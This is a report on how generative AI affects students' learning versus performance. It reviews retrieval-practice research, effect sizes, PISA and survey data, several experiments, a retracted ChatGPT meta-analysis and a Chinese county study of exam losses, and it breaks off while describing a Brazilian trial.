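# Generative AI in teaching: risks to students' thinking and to teachers' professional role

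## What schools are deciding when they bring in generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code in response to a request. Its most familiar form is the chatbot, which answers typed questions in ordinary prose. The American company OpenAI released the best-known chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. A student can paste in a homework question and get a finished answer, and a teacher can ask for a lesson plan or comments on thirty essays.

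Schools that adopt generative AI, or find their students already using it, have to decide which mental work students may hand to it, such as checking spelling, summarising a chapter or working out an argument. They also have to decide which parts of teaching to hand to it, such as planning, explaining, marking or choosing what a student does next. Automating teaching means letting software do work that a teacher did.

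The decisions need separate treatment because the risks fall on different people. A student who has AI write an essay may never learn to write one. A teacher who has AI do the marking already knows how to mark, but that skill may fade over the years, and students may get worse judgements in the meantime. The decisions also interact. If a chatbot writes the essay and another program marks it, the student gets a grade without practising writing, and the teacher neither practises marking nor finds out what the class misunderstood.

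### Performance and learning

A fifteen-year-old who has read *Great Expectations* might be asked to write eight hundred words on whether Pip, its hero, deserves his unhappiness. She could have a chatbot write a fluent essay, change some phrases so that it sounds like her, hand it in and get a high mark. Three weeks later, in an exam without a chatbot, she may not know how to begin answering a question about a different novel.

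The homework mark measured her performance, which is how good a student's work is while help is available. The exam measured her learning, which is a lasting change in what a student can do without help. Researchers usually measure learning with an unaided test, which students take without AI or any other assistance. The teacher set the essay about Pip so that she would go back to the text, choose evidence and put it in order, and the chatbot did all of that for her.

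Psychologists drew this distinction long before chatbots. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) traces it to maze experiments with rats around 1930. It defines learning as a relatively permanent change in knowledge or behaviour that supports long-term retention and transfer, and performance as what an observer can measure during practice or straight after it. Pan and Bjork (2020) describe retention as keeping knowledge over weeks, months and years. Transfer means applying it in situations unlike the lesson, which for the student above would be the second novel.

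Help during practice can improve performance while reducing learning. In a 1968 study that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, people practised tracking a moving target with a joystick, some of them while another person physically guided their movements. The guided group did better during training, but six weeks later it did worse than the unguided group and had retained no more than people who had only watched. Tracking a target is very different from literary criticism, but Soderstrom and Bjork find the same reversal in many other tasks, including verbal ones.

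### Why effort matters

One reason for the reversal is that recalling something strengthens the memory of it. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 120 undergraduates read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. Each student then reread one passage and wrote down as much as they could remember of the other, with no feedback. On a final test, students tested after five minutes recalled 81% of the reread passage and 75% of the self-tested one, while those tested after a week recalled 42% and 56%. Psychologists call this self-testing retrieval practice.

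A second experiment, with 180 students, found a larger difference. Some students read a passage about fourteen times over four study periods. Others read it three or four times in one study period, then tried three times to recall it. A week later, the students who had only read the passage remembered 40% of it, and those who had practised recalling it remembered 61%. Yet at the end of the study session, the students who had only read it were more confident that they would remember it.

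Producing an answer has a similar advantage over reading one. People remember a word better when they have had to supply it, such as the opposite of "hot", than when they have only read it. Soderstrom and Bjork note that researchers have replicated this result hundreds of times. Even a wrong guess helps under some conditions, provided the learner then sees the right answer.

The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but improve learning. Bjork and Yan (2016) discuss retrieval practice, spreading practice out over time, and mixing different kinds of task. They attribute the benefit to the deeper, more effortful processing that these conditions require. The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation behind the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, makes the same point by comparing learning to sport, since nobody gets fit by watching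 it. *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026) quotes the OECD's description of learning as "a productive cognitive struggle of the mind with new material".

Students are poor judges of which ways of studying work best. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of undergraduates thought that cramming practice together worked better than spacing it out, when in fact spacing works better. A school that leaves students to decide which kinds of AI help are good for them is relying on a judgement that students often get wrong.

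Difficulty helps students learn only once they know enough to get through it. Recall practice requires something to recall, and Roediger and Karpicke's students had read the passage first. A beginner who attempts an algebra problem with no idea of the method will probably learn little and may come to dislike algebra. Research on worked examples, which the psychologist John Sweller began in the 1980s, found that novices often learn more from studying solved problems than from attempting the same problems unaided. At that stage, students can learn from a good explanation, whether it comes from a book, a teacher or a chatbot. As they become able to work through problems themselves, they should get fewer explanations.

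Beginners are also the students least able to tell whether an explanation is sound, or whether they have understood it. Kathleen Walker and Mihaela Vorvoreanu of Microsoft, in *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), report evidence that students in the early stages of a skill can rush through the steps and mistake their use of AI for progress. They advise against introducing AI before students have mastered the basics of a subject. Since Microsoft sells AI tools, this advice runs against its commercial interest and deserves some weight. It also leaves a gap, because students who have not mastered the basics most need explanations repeated when no teacher is available.

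### Cognitive offloading

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool. People do it all the time and mostly lose nothing they care about. Someone who writes a shopping list may get worse at remembering groceries, but they still buy what they need, and they weren't trying to get better at memorising lists.

In school, the mental work is often the whole point of an assignment. Walker and Vorvoreanu contrast this with industry, where the goal is productivity and a tool that halves the time it takes to write a report is a plain gain. They cite an experiment in which high school mathematics students did more practice exercises with AI but scored 17% lower on a later test than students who had never had it.

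The same use of a tool can be harmless in one lesson and harmful in another. A spelling checker does little harm when a student is writing an essay on the causes of the First World War, but it defeats the purpose of a spelling test. A chatbot's summary of a long article may be a sensible shortcut for a student deciding which of ten articles to read, but a student who is meant to be learning to summarise misses the practice. A school-wide rule that permits or forbids "summarising with AI" will be wrong in some classrooms, so the teacher has to ask what the task is meant to teach.

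It is hard to decide which tasks students can offload to AI, because some work that looks like drudgery is practice for something else. Summarising a chapter trains students to separate its main claim from its examples, which they will need to do when they argue with the chapter. Offloading is safest when the student already has the skill, or when neither the current lesson nor a later one depends on it.

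### How to read an effect size

Studies of AI in schools use different tests with different maximum marks, so researchers use a common unit, the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores are spread.

Suppose a class of ten takes a test out of 100, and two students get each of these scores: 45, 55, 60, 65 and 75. The average is 60, and the scores are 15, 5, 0, 5 and 15 marks away from it. The squares of those distances (225, 25, 0, 25 and 225) average 100. The standard deviation (SD) is the square root of that, or 10 marks.

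Now suppose a second class, with the same spread, has used a new tutoring program and averages 65. The gap is 5 marks, which divided by the SD of 10 gives an effect size of 0.5 SD. A gap of 2 marks on a test with an SD of 4 would be the same effect size. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a gain of 0.5 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to above about 69% of it, and a gain of 0.2 SD to above about 58%.

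*The Use of Retrieval Practice in the Health Professions*, a 2025 review, reports that retrieval practice has an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations, based on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The effect is also about 0.5 in real classrooms, and about 0.4 on tests that ask students to apply what they learned to something new.

An effect size is only as informative as the test used to measure it. In Roediger and Karpicke's first experiment, rereading led to scores 0.52 SD higher than self-testing on a test five minutes later, but 0.83 SD lower on a test a week later. Someone selling a rereading program could truthfully cite the five-minute result and leave out the other.

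### How much students already use AI

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a poll of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned it in December 2025 with sponsorship from the study-software company Kortext. Some 95% of the students used AI in some way, and 94% had used it to help with assessed work. The most common use in assessed work was explaining concepts, at 61%. A quarter had included AI-generated text after editing it, and 12% had included AI text directly, up from 3% two years earlier.

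More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the PISA test in 2025. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, 46% of students in OECD countries use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the same report, reports that about one student in five uses chatbots almost daily, while 14% never or almost never use them for any of the schoolwork purposes in the questionnaire.

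In PISA, students who used AI for specific tasks, such as summarising or drafting, scored around 20 points lower in science than those who did not, a gap the OECD equates to about a year of schooling. The OECD originally set the PISA scale so that one standard deviation was about 100 points, so the same gap is roughly 0.2 standard deviations, which sounds much less alarming. Students who used AI weekly to help them learn in general scored about the same as non-users, once the OECD had allowed for social background.

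The OECD warns that non-users' higher scores may reflect who takes up AI and how they use it. PISA measures each student only once, so its data cannot show whether using chatbots lowered students' scores or weaker students were more likely to use them. Hong, writing in *Fortune*, therefore overstated the OECD's finding by reporting that AI had led to a drop in test scores. Non-users tend to come from poorer homes, so social background is unlikely to explain their lead, but prior attainment could well do so. Hong also notes that PISA scores were falling long before chatbots were available.

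### From teaching machines to chatbots

Attempts to automate teaching go back a century. In the 1920s the American psychologist Sidney Pressey built a device that displayed multiple-choice questions and, on one setting, moved on only when the student pressed the key for the right answer. In the 1950s B. F. Skinner built a machine that taught a subject in very small steps and had students write each answer before they uncovered the correct one. From the 1970s researchers developed intelligent tutoring systems, which use a model of the subject and a running estimate of what the student knows to choose the next problem or hint. Algebra tutors from Carnegie Mellon University reached many American schools in the 1990s. All of these systems needed specialists to prepare the material topic by topic, and none could write a paragraph about a character in a novel.

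Generative AI removes that limit. One chatbot will attempt almost any task that a school sets, in any subject, with no preparation. It also changes who answers the questions. Pressey's and Skinner's machines presented a question, and the student had to retrieve or produce something before anything else happened. With an ordinary chatbot, the student asks and the software answers, unless the school chooses to have it set up to behave more like a tutor.

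The older machines also reached students through schools, which bought them and decided who used them. A chatbot needs only a phone, and ChatGPT has a free version. Among the British undergraduates, 37% agreed that their institution encouraged them to use AI and 36% disagreed, but nearly all of them used it, which shows how little use depends on permission. A school still controls its own classrooms and exam halls, the software it pays for and the work it marks, but at home, a rule about homework works only as far as students choose to follow it.

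## How to tell whether AI helped students learn or only improved their work

Meta-analyses of generative AI in education report very different average effects. *Generative AI in Education*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 53 studies, puts the gain in student achievement at 1.19 standard deviations (SD), which would move a student from the middle of a group to above 88% of it. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled ten studies of students learning to program and found a gain of 0.14 SD, which they could not distinguish from zero. The two analyses cover different subjects, but they also measure different outcomes. The larger figure combines test scores with course grades, and students may earn part of a grade on work they did with AI.

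Six questions about the underlying studies can help a reader interpret such averages. Was the outcome measured by a test taken without AI? How long after the lesson did students take it? What did the comparison group do instead? Did both groups study for the same amount of time? Was the tool an ordinary chatbot or a specialized one? Did the researchers decide who used the tool, or did the students choose?

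### An experiment that answers all six

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, addressed these questions in one experiment. In spring 2025 they brought 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, into computer rooms and gave each one a topic that few of them knew: blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about the topic and write an essay of about 500 words. The researchers randomly chose which rooms could use AI. In those rooms, every computer had ChatGPT open and logged in. In the others, students could use Google, Wikipedia and the library's website, but no chatbot.

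Immediately afterwards, everyone took a five-question multiple-choice test without help. About a week later, 205 of them returned to take a ten-question test and write a second essay, again without help. Nobody had told them to expect more tests, and none reported studying in between.

### The test

If students keep AI during the test, their scores can improve even when they haven't learned more. Contractor and Reyes review an earlier experiment that taught programming to 69 children and teenagers, some of whom had an AI code writer. Those with the code writer did 1.67 SD better than the others while they could use it, but very slightly worse on an unaided test just afterwards. Maier and colleagues pooled ten programming studies, three of which let the AI group use AI in the exam. Whether a study allowed this separated the results more sharply than any other feature they examined.

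Students' opinions cannot replace a test. At Middlebury, students with AI scored better than those without it but rated their knowledge no higher. Students without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores on a test a week later by 25.5 points, but the actual gain was 3.9 points.

The timing of a test can also reverse a result, as it did for the students who reread a passage instead of recalling it. In the programming experiment, the delay favoured AI. A week later, the children who had practised with it did 0.41 SD better at modifying code, though the difference was only marginally significant. Contractor and Reyes list a retention test a week later for only this one of the 14 earlier experiments.

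### The comparison

Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, describe a common flaw in studies of ChatGPT, which is that one group solves problems with it and the other with no resources at all. If the first group learns more, the cause may be ChatGPT, or it may be having any help. They cite a fairer study in which one group learned through dialogue with ChatGPT and the other through dialogue with a teacher the researchers had trained for it.

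The meaning of a study's result depends on what the AI was compared with. AI that is better than no help may be no better than a textbook, and AI that only matches a good human tutor may still be well worth having. Contractor and Reyes gave all their students a short introductory text and let the comparison group search the web, so their result shows what ChatGPT added to the resources students had before ChatGPT.

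Contractor and Reyes also held study time nearly equal. Students without AI spent 32.6 minutes on average, and those with it spent 0.2 minutes less. The comparison therefore measures how much students learn per minute. Schools also need to know how long students study, because students often use AI to finish homework sooner. If AI raised learning per minute by a fifth but students stopped after half the time, they would learn 40% less. A study of Chinese secondary students found that the exam losses from AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Contractor and Reyes warn against taking their result as a sign that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

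### The tool, and who chose to use it

"AI" may mean an unrestricted chatbot, which gives full answers on request, or a restricted tutor, which gives hints and questions before or instead of answers. Middlebury's students had the first kind, ordinary ChatGPT. Results for one kind don't carry over to the other. In a trial in Turkish high schools, an unrestricted chatbot lowered students' mathematics exam scores, but a restricted tutor did not. A purpose-built tool isn't necessarily better, though. At the Technical University of Munich, students learned no more with a purpose-built programming tutor or ordinary ChatGPT than they did without AI.

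When students choose whether to use AI, as they did in PISA, the users may differ from the non-users from the start. Random assignment addresses this problem because it tends to make the groups alike. At Middlebury, the two groups' average college grades were almost identical, at 3.69 and 3.67 out of 4.

### One result in three units

Students without AI answered 56.3% of the questions correctly on the same-day test. Students in the AI rooms scored 7.2 percentage points higher, after statistical adjustment for small differences between the groups. The same gain can be reported as 13%, because 7.2 is 13% of 56.3, or as 0.28 standard deviations, because the comparison group's scores had a standard deviation of about 25 points. The test had five questions worth 20 points each, so the gain was about a third of a question per student.

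A week later the gap was 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD. That was 54% of the original gain in points but about three-quarters of it in SD, because scores on the later, longer test were less spread out. The gain can therefore seem more or less lasting depending on which figure someone quotes.

The sample is too small to settle that argument. If AI made no difference, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the first about 2 times in 100, and one at least as large as the second about 7 times in 100. The delayed gain just misses the usual cutoff for statistical significance, which is fewer than 5 in 100, and the data fit anything from no lasting effect to one of about 0.4 SD. The drop from 7.2 points to 3.9 could also be luck.

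Contractor and Reyes call the same-day gain large because the median effect in 747 randomised trials of educational programmes is 0.10 SD. That comparison makes the gain from AI look more impressive than it is, because those trials used standardised tests, on which scores are hard to raise, whereas the Middlebury students answered a few questions on a topic they had just spent half an hour studying.

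### Being offered AI and using it

About 30% of the students in the AI rooms never used ChatGPT. The 7.2 points therefore measure the effect of being offered AI, averaged over everyone in those rooms. If the offer did nothing for students who ignored it, the whole gain must have come from the other 70%, who would have gained about 10 points on average (7.2 ÷ 0.7). Contractor and Reyes's fuller calculation gives 10.4 points, or 0.41 SD.

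A school deciding whether to allow AI needs the smaller figure, because it can permit a chatbot but cannot make every student use it well, while a student deciding whether to use one needs the larger figure. Neither figure predicts how students who chose not to use the chatbot would be affected if a teacher required them to use it.

### Why the same tool can raise or lower learning

To account for these results, Contractor and Reyes built a mathematical model. A student divides effort between research, which means reading and searching, and writing. Without AI, the student's knowledge K and the quality of the essay Q are

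K = θᵣ·r + θ_w·w and Q = w + φ·K

Here r and w are the student's effort on research and writing, each θ is the knowledge gained per unit of that effort, and φ is how much that knowledge shows in the essay. The student values both knowledge and a good essay, and finds each extra unit of effort harder than the last.

In the model, AI can be a tutor or a ghostwriter. As a tutor, it helps the student learn more from research. As a ghostwriter, it supplies a finished essay whose mark the student can't improve by reading or writing more. The student still cares about knowing the subject but no longer has the mark as a reason to work, and so does less research and less writing.

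If every constant in the model equals 1, a student without AI ends up with 5 units of knowledge. If AI tutoring makes research 50% more productive, a student who still writes the essay reaches 7.5, but one who has AI write it reaches only 3.25, less than with no AI. Handing over the essay can still be rational in the model. The student's own essay would have a quality of 10.5, but they are better off submitting an AI essay of quality above about 7.4 because it saves them effort. The more students care about knowing the subject, the better the AI essay must be for them to choose it.

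Contractor and Reyes designed the model to fit results they already had, so its fit to those results doesn't test it. The model also predicts that students will lose any advantage from ghostwriting when they work unaided but keep the knowledge they gained from tutoring.

### Results by type of use

A research assistant read the students' ChatGPT conversations and grouped the users by what they had asked for. The table shows the difference between each group and the students without AI, in standard deviations (SD).

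| How students used ChatGPT | Students | Same-day test | First essay, AI allowed | Test a week later | Second essay, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To explain and give feedback | 46 | +0.34 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| To write for them | 7 | +0.29 | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |
| Both | 20 | +0.58 | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |

As predicted, students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in by far the best first essays but had no advantage a week later.

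These comparisons are much weaker than the main one. Students were randomly assigned to the AI rooms, but they chose how to use AI. The seven who had it write for them had already scored 43% on a test before the lesson, against 27% for those who used it for explanations, so the groups differed from the start. Seven students are also too few for a reliable estimate, and their poor result on the later test could easily be due to chance. The collapse of their essay advantage is less likely to be due to chance, but it was almost inevitable, since a detector flagged 86% of the text in their first essays as AI-generated.

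The sorting of students into groups is uncertain. When the researchers had an AI model label the same conversations, 18 students fell into the ghostwriting group instead of seven. Contractor and Reyes put 32% of users in that group in the July 2026 version of the paper, but 9% in the October version. Other experiments support the idea that explanations help and ghostwriting doesn't, but this one can only illustrate it.

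### Rule-breaking on the first test

Some students cheated on the same-day test by looking things up, and those in the AI rooms did so more often. The share of students whom supervisors caught was 5.6 percentage points higher in those rooms, and the share who later admitted cheating was 9.6 percentage points higher. To estimate how much this raised scores, Contractor and Reyes multiplied each difference by the score gap between rule-breakers and everyone else, which was 22.1 points for those caught and 16.4 for those who confessed. By this estimate, cheating explains 1.2 or 1.6 points of the 7.2-point gain, or about a fifth.

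The correction may be too small. Dropping the students who admitted to violations cut the effect by nearly half, from 0.28 to 0.15 SD, although dropping only those whom supervisors had caught left it at 0.24. On the test a week later, supervisors saw no violations and no student admitted to one, so it is the better guide to learning, even though its result is less certain.

### What an average hides

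Contractor and Reyes also pooled the 14 earlier experiments, all of which used random assignment, an unaided assessment and a comparison group without AI. The average effect was 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of averages the data support) of 0.08 to 0.29.

The average covers very different lessons, including those for medical interns in China, university students learning Esperanto in Nottingham, and 12- to 14-year-olds learning mathematics in Sierra Leone. It also combines very different results from the same software. In one experiment, engineering students who used an AI assistant with a structured set of prompts did 0.86 SD better than students who had only the lecture slides, while those who used the assistant without guidance did 0.09 SD better. A school that buys the assistant but provides no guidance can expect a gain closer to 0.09 SD.

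A confidence interval describes the average effect, but a school wants to know what might happen in its own classrooms, where the range of possible results is wider. František Bartoš and colleagues estimated that range in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* (2026), which gathers 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses, including studies of older kinds of AI. They found strong signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Correcting for it reduced the average to 0.20 SD, about a third of its original size. The result of a further study might fall between −1.5 and +1.9 SD, so a school can infer almost nothing from the average about what to expect from a particular product.

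### The retracted meta-analysis

The best-known average comes from a meta-analysis that has since been retracted. Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan, of Hangzhou Normal University in China, published it in May 2025 in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Springer Nature journal. Across 51 studies, they reported that ChatGPT improved students' "learning performance" by 0.87 standard deviations. GovTech (2026) quotes their suggestion that governments "promote the integration of ChatGPT into education". Other researchers cited the paper more than 500 times, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026), and it spread widely on social media.

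The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, citing "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that "undermine the confidence the Editor can place in the validity of the analysis". 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026) reproduces the retraction notice, which doesn't list the discrepancies. According to the notice, Wang and Fan had not responded to the journal's correspondence about the retraction.

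Other researchers had already described many of the problems with Wang and Fan's meta-analysis. The preprint *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* reported numerous mistakes in copying data from the original studies and urged the journal's editors to consider retraction. Another preprint, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, reanalysed the results and found no evidence of benefit after correcting for publication bias. Lawson and colleagues checked the 51 underlying studies one by one and found a duplicate, a paper that had itself been retracted, and another meta-analysis. In eight of the 36 comparisons that appeared to measure learning directly, the ChatGPT group was allowed to use ChatGPT in the final test.

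Lawson and colleagues then asked whether each ChatGPT group had the same teaching methods, practice and study time as its comparison group. Only 3 of the 46 comparisons clearly met this standard. The other 43 weren't necessarily unfair, because many of the original papers described their lessons in too little detail to tell. When Lawson and colleagues gave those papers the benefit of the doubt, 29 of the 46 comparisons met it.

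An earlier and equally prominent meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, which covered 62 studies and reported a gain of 0.70 SD, has much the same faults. Seven of its 48 direct comparisons allowed ChatGPT in the final test, and 6 of 63 clearly matched teaching, practice and time. Because 31 of Wang and Fan's 51 articles also appear in Deng and colleagues' collection, the agreement between the two reviews is not independent confirmation.

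The problem extends well beyond these two. In *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, published in Code Acts in Education, Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh describes an audit by Patrick O'Neill, who concluded that none of the meta-analyses he examined gave a valid basis for its claims. Not all meta-analyses have shown the same weaknesses. One on mathematics learning, which is continually updated and listed by Stanford SCALE, a Stanford University research initiative, reported a gain of 0.57 SD in September 2026 and no evidence of publication bias. But a meta-analysis can be free of publication bias and still pool studies that compared ChatGPT with nothing or let students use it during the test.

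Williamson expects technology companies to fill the gap with their own trials. Google has already run one in Sierra Leone, and Contractor and Reyes include it among the 14 experiments in their average. The trial randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes either to use Google's AI tutor in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks or to continue as usual. The classes assigned to the tutor scored 0.26 SD higher on an unaided test. The trial's design is sounder than that of most studies in the retracted paper, but Google has a commercial interest in promoting its tutor.

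## Deciding what students may use a general chatbot for

Most students who use AI for schoolwork use a general chatbot at home, where no teacher can see them. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* reports that up to 84% of American high school students were using AI for schoolwork by mid-2025. The undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's study learned slightly more with ChatGPT, but they used it in a supervised room and studied for almost as long as the students without it. A fourteen-year-old using a chatbot at home can stop studying as soon as the worksheet is complete.

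### Thirty months in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 (ages 12 to 18) in one county in central China. The local education bureau supplied homework marks and 30 months of marks from monthly closed-book exams in up to nine subjects. The homework platform recorded when students opened and submitted each assignment. In June 2025 the bureau asked the students when they had first used generative AI. The share who had used it rose from almost none in 2022 to about 80%, and the most popular tools were Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

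Strömberg and colleagues compared students who started using AI with students who never did, before and after the month of adoption. Suppose the adopters' average score is 100 in the month before they start and 82 six months later, while the other group's average goes from 100 to 102. The adopters lost 18 points when they would probably have gained 2, so the estimated effect is −20. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount if nobody had used AI.

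Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been, and their monthly exam scores were 20% lower. Their time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45. The negative effect on exam scores grew for about six months and then levelled off. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students needed time to learn to hand over their homework to AI, and that gaps in their learning built up.

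Students in grades 9 and 12 also took the entrance exams for high school and university. On average, AI users scored about 7% lower on both. Those who had started using AI at least two years earlier scored 24% lower on the high school exam and 18% lower on the university exam. These exams cover several years of work, so a student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of the material without it.

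The two-year figures are less certain than the monthly ones. Strömberg and colleagues compared early starters with late starters on entrance exams that each student sat once, rather than tracking the same students' scores over two years. Few students used AI before mid-2023, so the losses of 18% and 24% come from a small and possibly unusual group.

### Who lost most

The table shows the estimated fall in monthly exam scores six to ten months after students started using AI.

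| Group | Fall in exam scores |
|---|---|
| Social sciences, such as politics and geography | 27% |
| Mathematics and sciences | 22% |
| English | 17% |
| Chinese | 9% |
| Lower secondary students | 24% |
| Upper secondary students | 17% |
| Boys | 21.6% |
| Girls | 18.4% |
| Top third of students before AI | 24% |
| Bottom third of students before AI | 16% |
| Students using AI for up to an hour a week | 5% |
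| Students using AI for five hours a week or more | 30% |

Teachers told the researchers that older students had more supervised work and used AI less freely, which may explain their smaller losses. Most of the gap between boys and girls disappears once the researchers account for boys' longer hours with AI. The strongest students lost the most, so schools may be wrong to trust them to use chatbots as they like.

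Students reported using AI most in mathematics (66%) and English (55%), and only 30% to 40% reported using it in each of the other subjects, yet the largest losses were in the social sciences. Perhaps homework in those subjects is easier to hand over completely to AI. Some students who took up AI may also have been losing interest in school generally, which would lower their marks even in subjects where they did not use it.

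### Homework done in 45 minutes

Strömberg and colleagues could not see what students typed into their chatbots, so they inferred it from how long their homework took. Students without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment, and those who took longer got better marks on both homework and exams. More than half of the AI users finished in 20 to 50 minutes. Their homework marks were about what a chatbot would get, and their exam marks were very low.

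The researchers classed AI users who finished in under 50 minutes as outsourcing their homework. By that rule, 81% of those who had used AI for more than five months were outsourcing. Half of these longer-term users finished in under 45 minutes, which the researchers took to mean they had handed the whole assignment to AI. The cut-off is a reasonable guess, but it will misclassify some students, such as those who worked faster after AI explained a method to them.

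AI users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes on their homework did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time. *The Economist* concluded that AI can make learning more productive for students who use it intelligently. Benjamin Riley rejects that conclusion in his August 2026 essay *The 50 Percent Problem*, pointing out that these students did no better in exams than non-users and that few AI users kept up the longest hours. Strömberg told him by email that only 20 AI users had ever spent 75 minutes on homework, each in a single month.

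Riley is right that a school cannot base its rules on the students who kept up their hours, because most did not. The results of those who did still matter, because they suggest that the loss comes from skipping the work, not from using a chatbot. Riley's essay also overstates how many students fully outsourced their homework. It says half of all students, but the paper's figure is half of the longer-term AI users. *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (2026), the version in the magazine *Education Next*, also applies the figure only to users.

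### How far to trust the size of the loss

A 20% fall in the monthly average equals 1.4 standard deviations (SD), enough to take a student from the middle of the group to below about 92% of it. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes compares this fall with the 0.31 SD gain from a leading trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria.

Much of that effect size comes from averaging scores across subjects. A student may be strong in history and weak in physics, so averaging seven to nine subjects partly cancels out the highs and lows and makes students look more alike. The averages had an SD of 14.7 points, while scores in a single subject had an SD of about 29. A 20-point loss is therefore 1.4 SD on the average but only about 0.7 SD in a typical subject. In mathematics, the loss was 0.84 SD. Most education studies test one subject, so the single-subject figures are the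 ones to compare with other studies, though they are still very large.

Averaging should not have shrunk the spread that much. If students' marks in eight subjects had a correlation of 0.5, which would be normal in a school, averaging them would reduce the SD by only a quarter. A reduction of half implies a correlation of about 0.14, which means that students who were good at mathematics were barely more likely than others to be good at physics. Careless marking might explain that in monthly tests, but the entrance exams show the same pattern, and two people mark those independently. The finding may still be right, but this is a reason to want it repeated elsewhere before relying on its size.

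The fall in scores is also large relative to the study time students gave up. They spent 2.2 to 2.8 fewer hours a week on homework, out of 42 to 44 hours of class and homework. Their study time therefore fell by 5% to 6%, while their scores fell by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues argue that homework teaches more per hour than other study because it is practice, and that students who outsource it probably also outsource other tasks and follow less in class.

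Students in the study chose whether to use AI, but before the adopters started, their exam scores differed from those of never-adopters by only about 0.2% and followed the same trend. Adopters also reported their own starting dates, sometimes years afterwards, although teachers had told them to look up when they had registered with the app. If they had given dates that were too late, their scores would have started falling before the reported month, but no such early fall appeared.

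Demombynes raises the harder problem that something else may have both pushed students towards AI and lowered their marks. For example, many Chinese children live apart from parents who have left to find work, and their marks suffer. Strömberg and colleagues answer that only five students who were not using AI saw their marks fall by 20% or more over six months. Such misfortunes therefore cannot explain most of the effect, but they may explain part of it.

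Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, adds that the platform measures homework time only indirectly and that the paper gives little information about how good the exams were. The concern about exam quality applies mainly to the monthly tests, which the schools' own teachers set. On the county-wide exams, the estimated loss was 23%.

There is strong evidence that unsupervised chatbot use lowered these students' learning, but weaker evidence that the loss was as large as 1.4 SD. The loss may also be shrinking. Measured five months after adoption, it fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, perhaps because students and teachers had adapted.

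### Word problems and graph problems

American data point in the same direction by a different method. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.2 million practice attempts from 2015 to 2025 on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require students to read a plot and manipulate it on screen. Changes in teaching or the platform should affect both kinds, but a chatbot should mainly affect the word problems.

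In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to the time they spent on graph problems, by 31% for high school students, 27% for college students and 9% for middle school students. Fifth graders' times did not change. These American figures are consistent with the larger losses among younger students in China, because they measure how much habits changed across a whole age group, and younger children may have had less access to chatbots.

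ALEKS also provides placement tests, which more than 400 American colleges use to assign new students to mathematics courses. On unsupervised tests, students' answer times on word problems fell by about 12% relative to graph problems, but they did not change on supervised tests. Students had therefore not become quicker at word problems in general.

Supervised tests also showed a loss of knowledge. Rismanchian and colleagues analyzed 6,698 answers to questions that the platform had chosen at random. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, though the data are consistent with a fall of 2% to 44%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

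A 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer is smaller than a 25% fall in the share of correct answers. If 80% of answers are correct, the odds are 4 to 1, and a 25% fall makes them 3 to 1, or 75% correct. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* equates the result with a drop from 80% correct to 60%, but that would cut the odds by more than 60%.

Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use can explain why supervised results fell while unsupervised results rose. But students might have used chatbots to cheat on the unsupervised tests while their reading got worse for some other reason. Weaker reading would hurt them more on word problems than on graphs. The researchers could not observe AI use, and the practice data and the test data come from different groups of students. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

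### Two trials with random assignment

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), Barcaui, a professor at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, randomly assigned 120 business undergraduates, rather than letting them choose, to prepare a ten-minute presentation either with ChatGPT or with only notes, library databases and ordinary web search. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group answered 57.5% of the questions correctly and the other group 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations.

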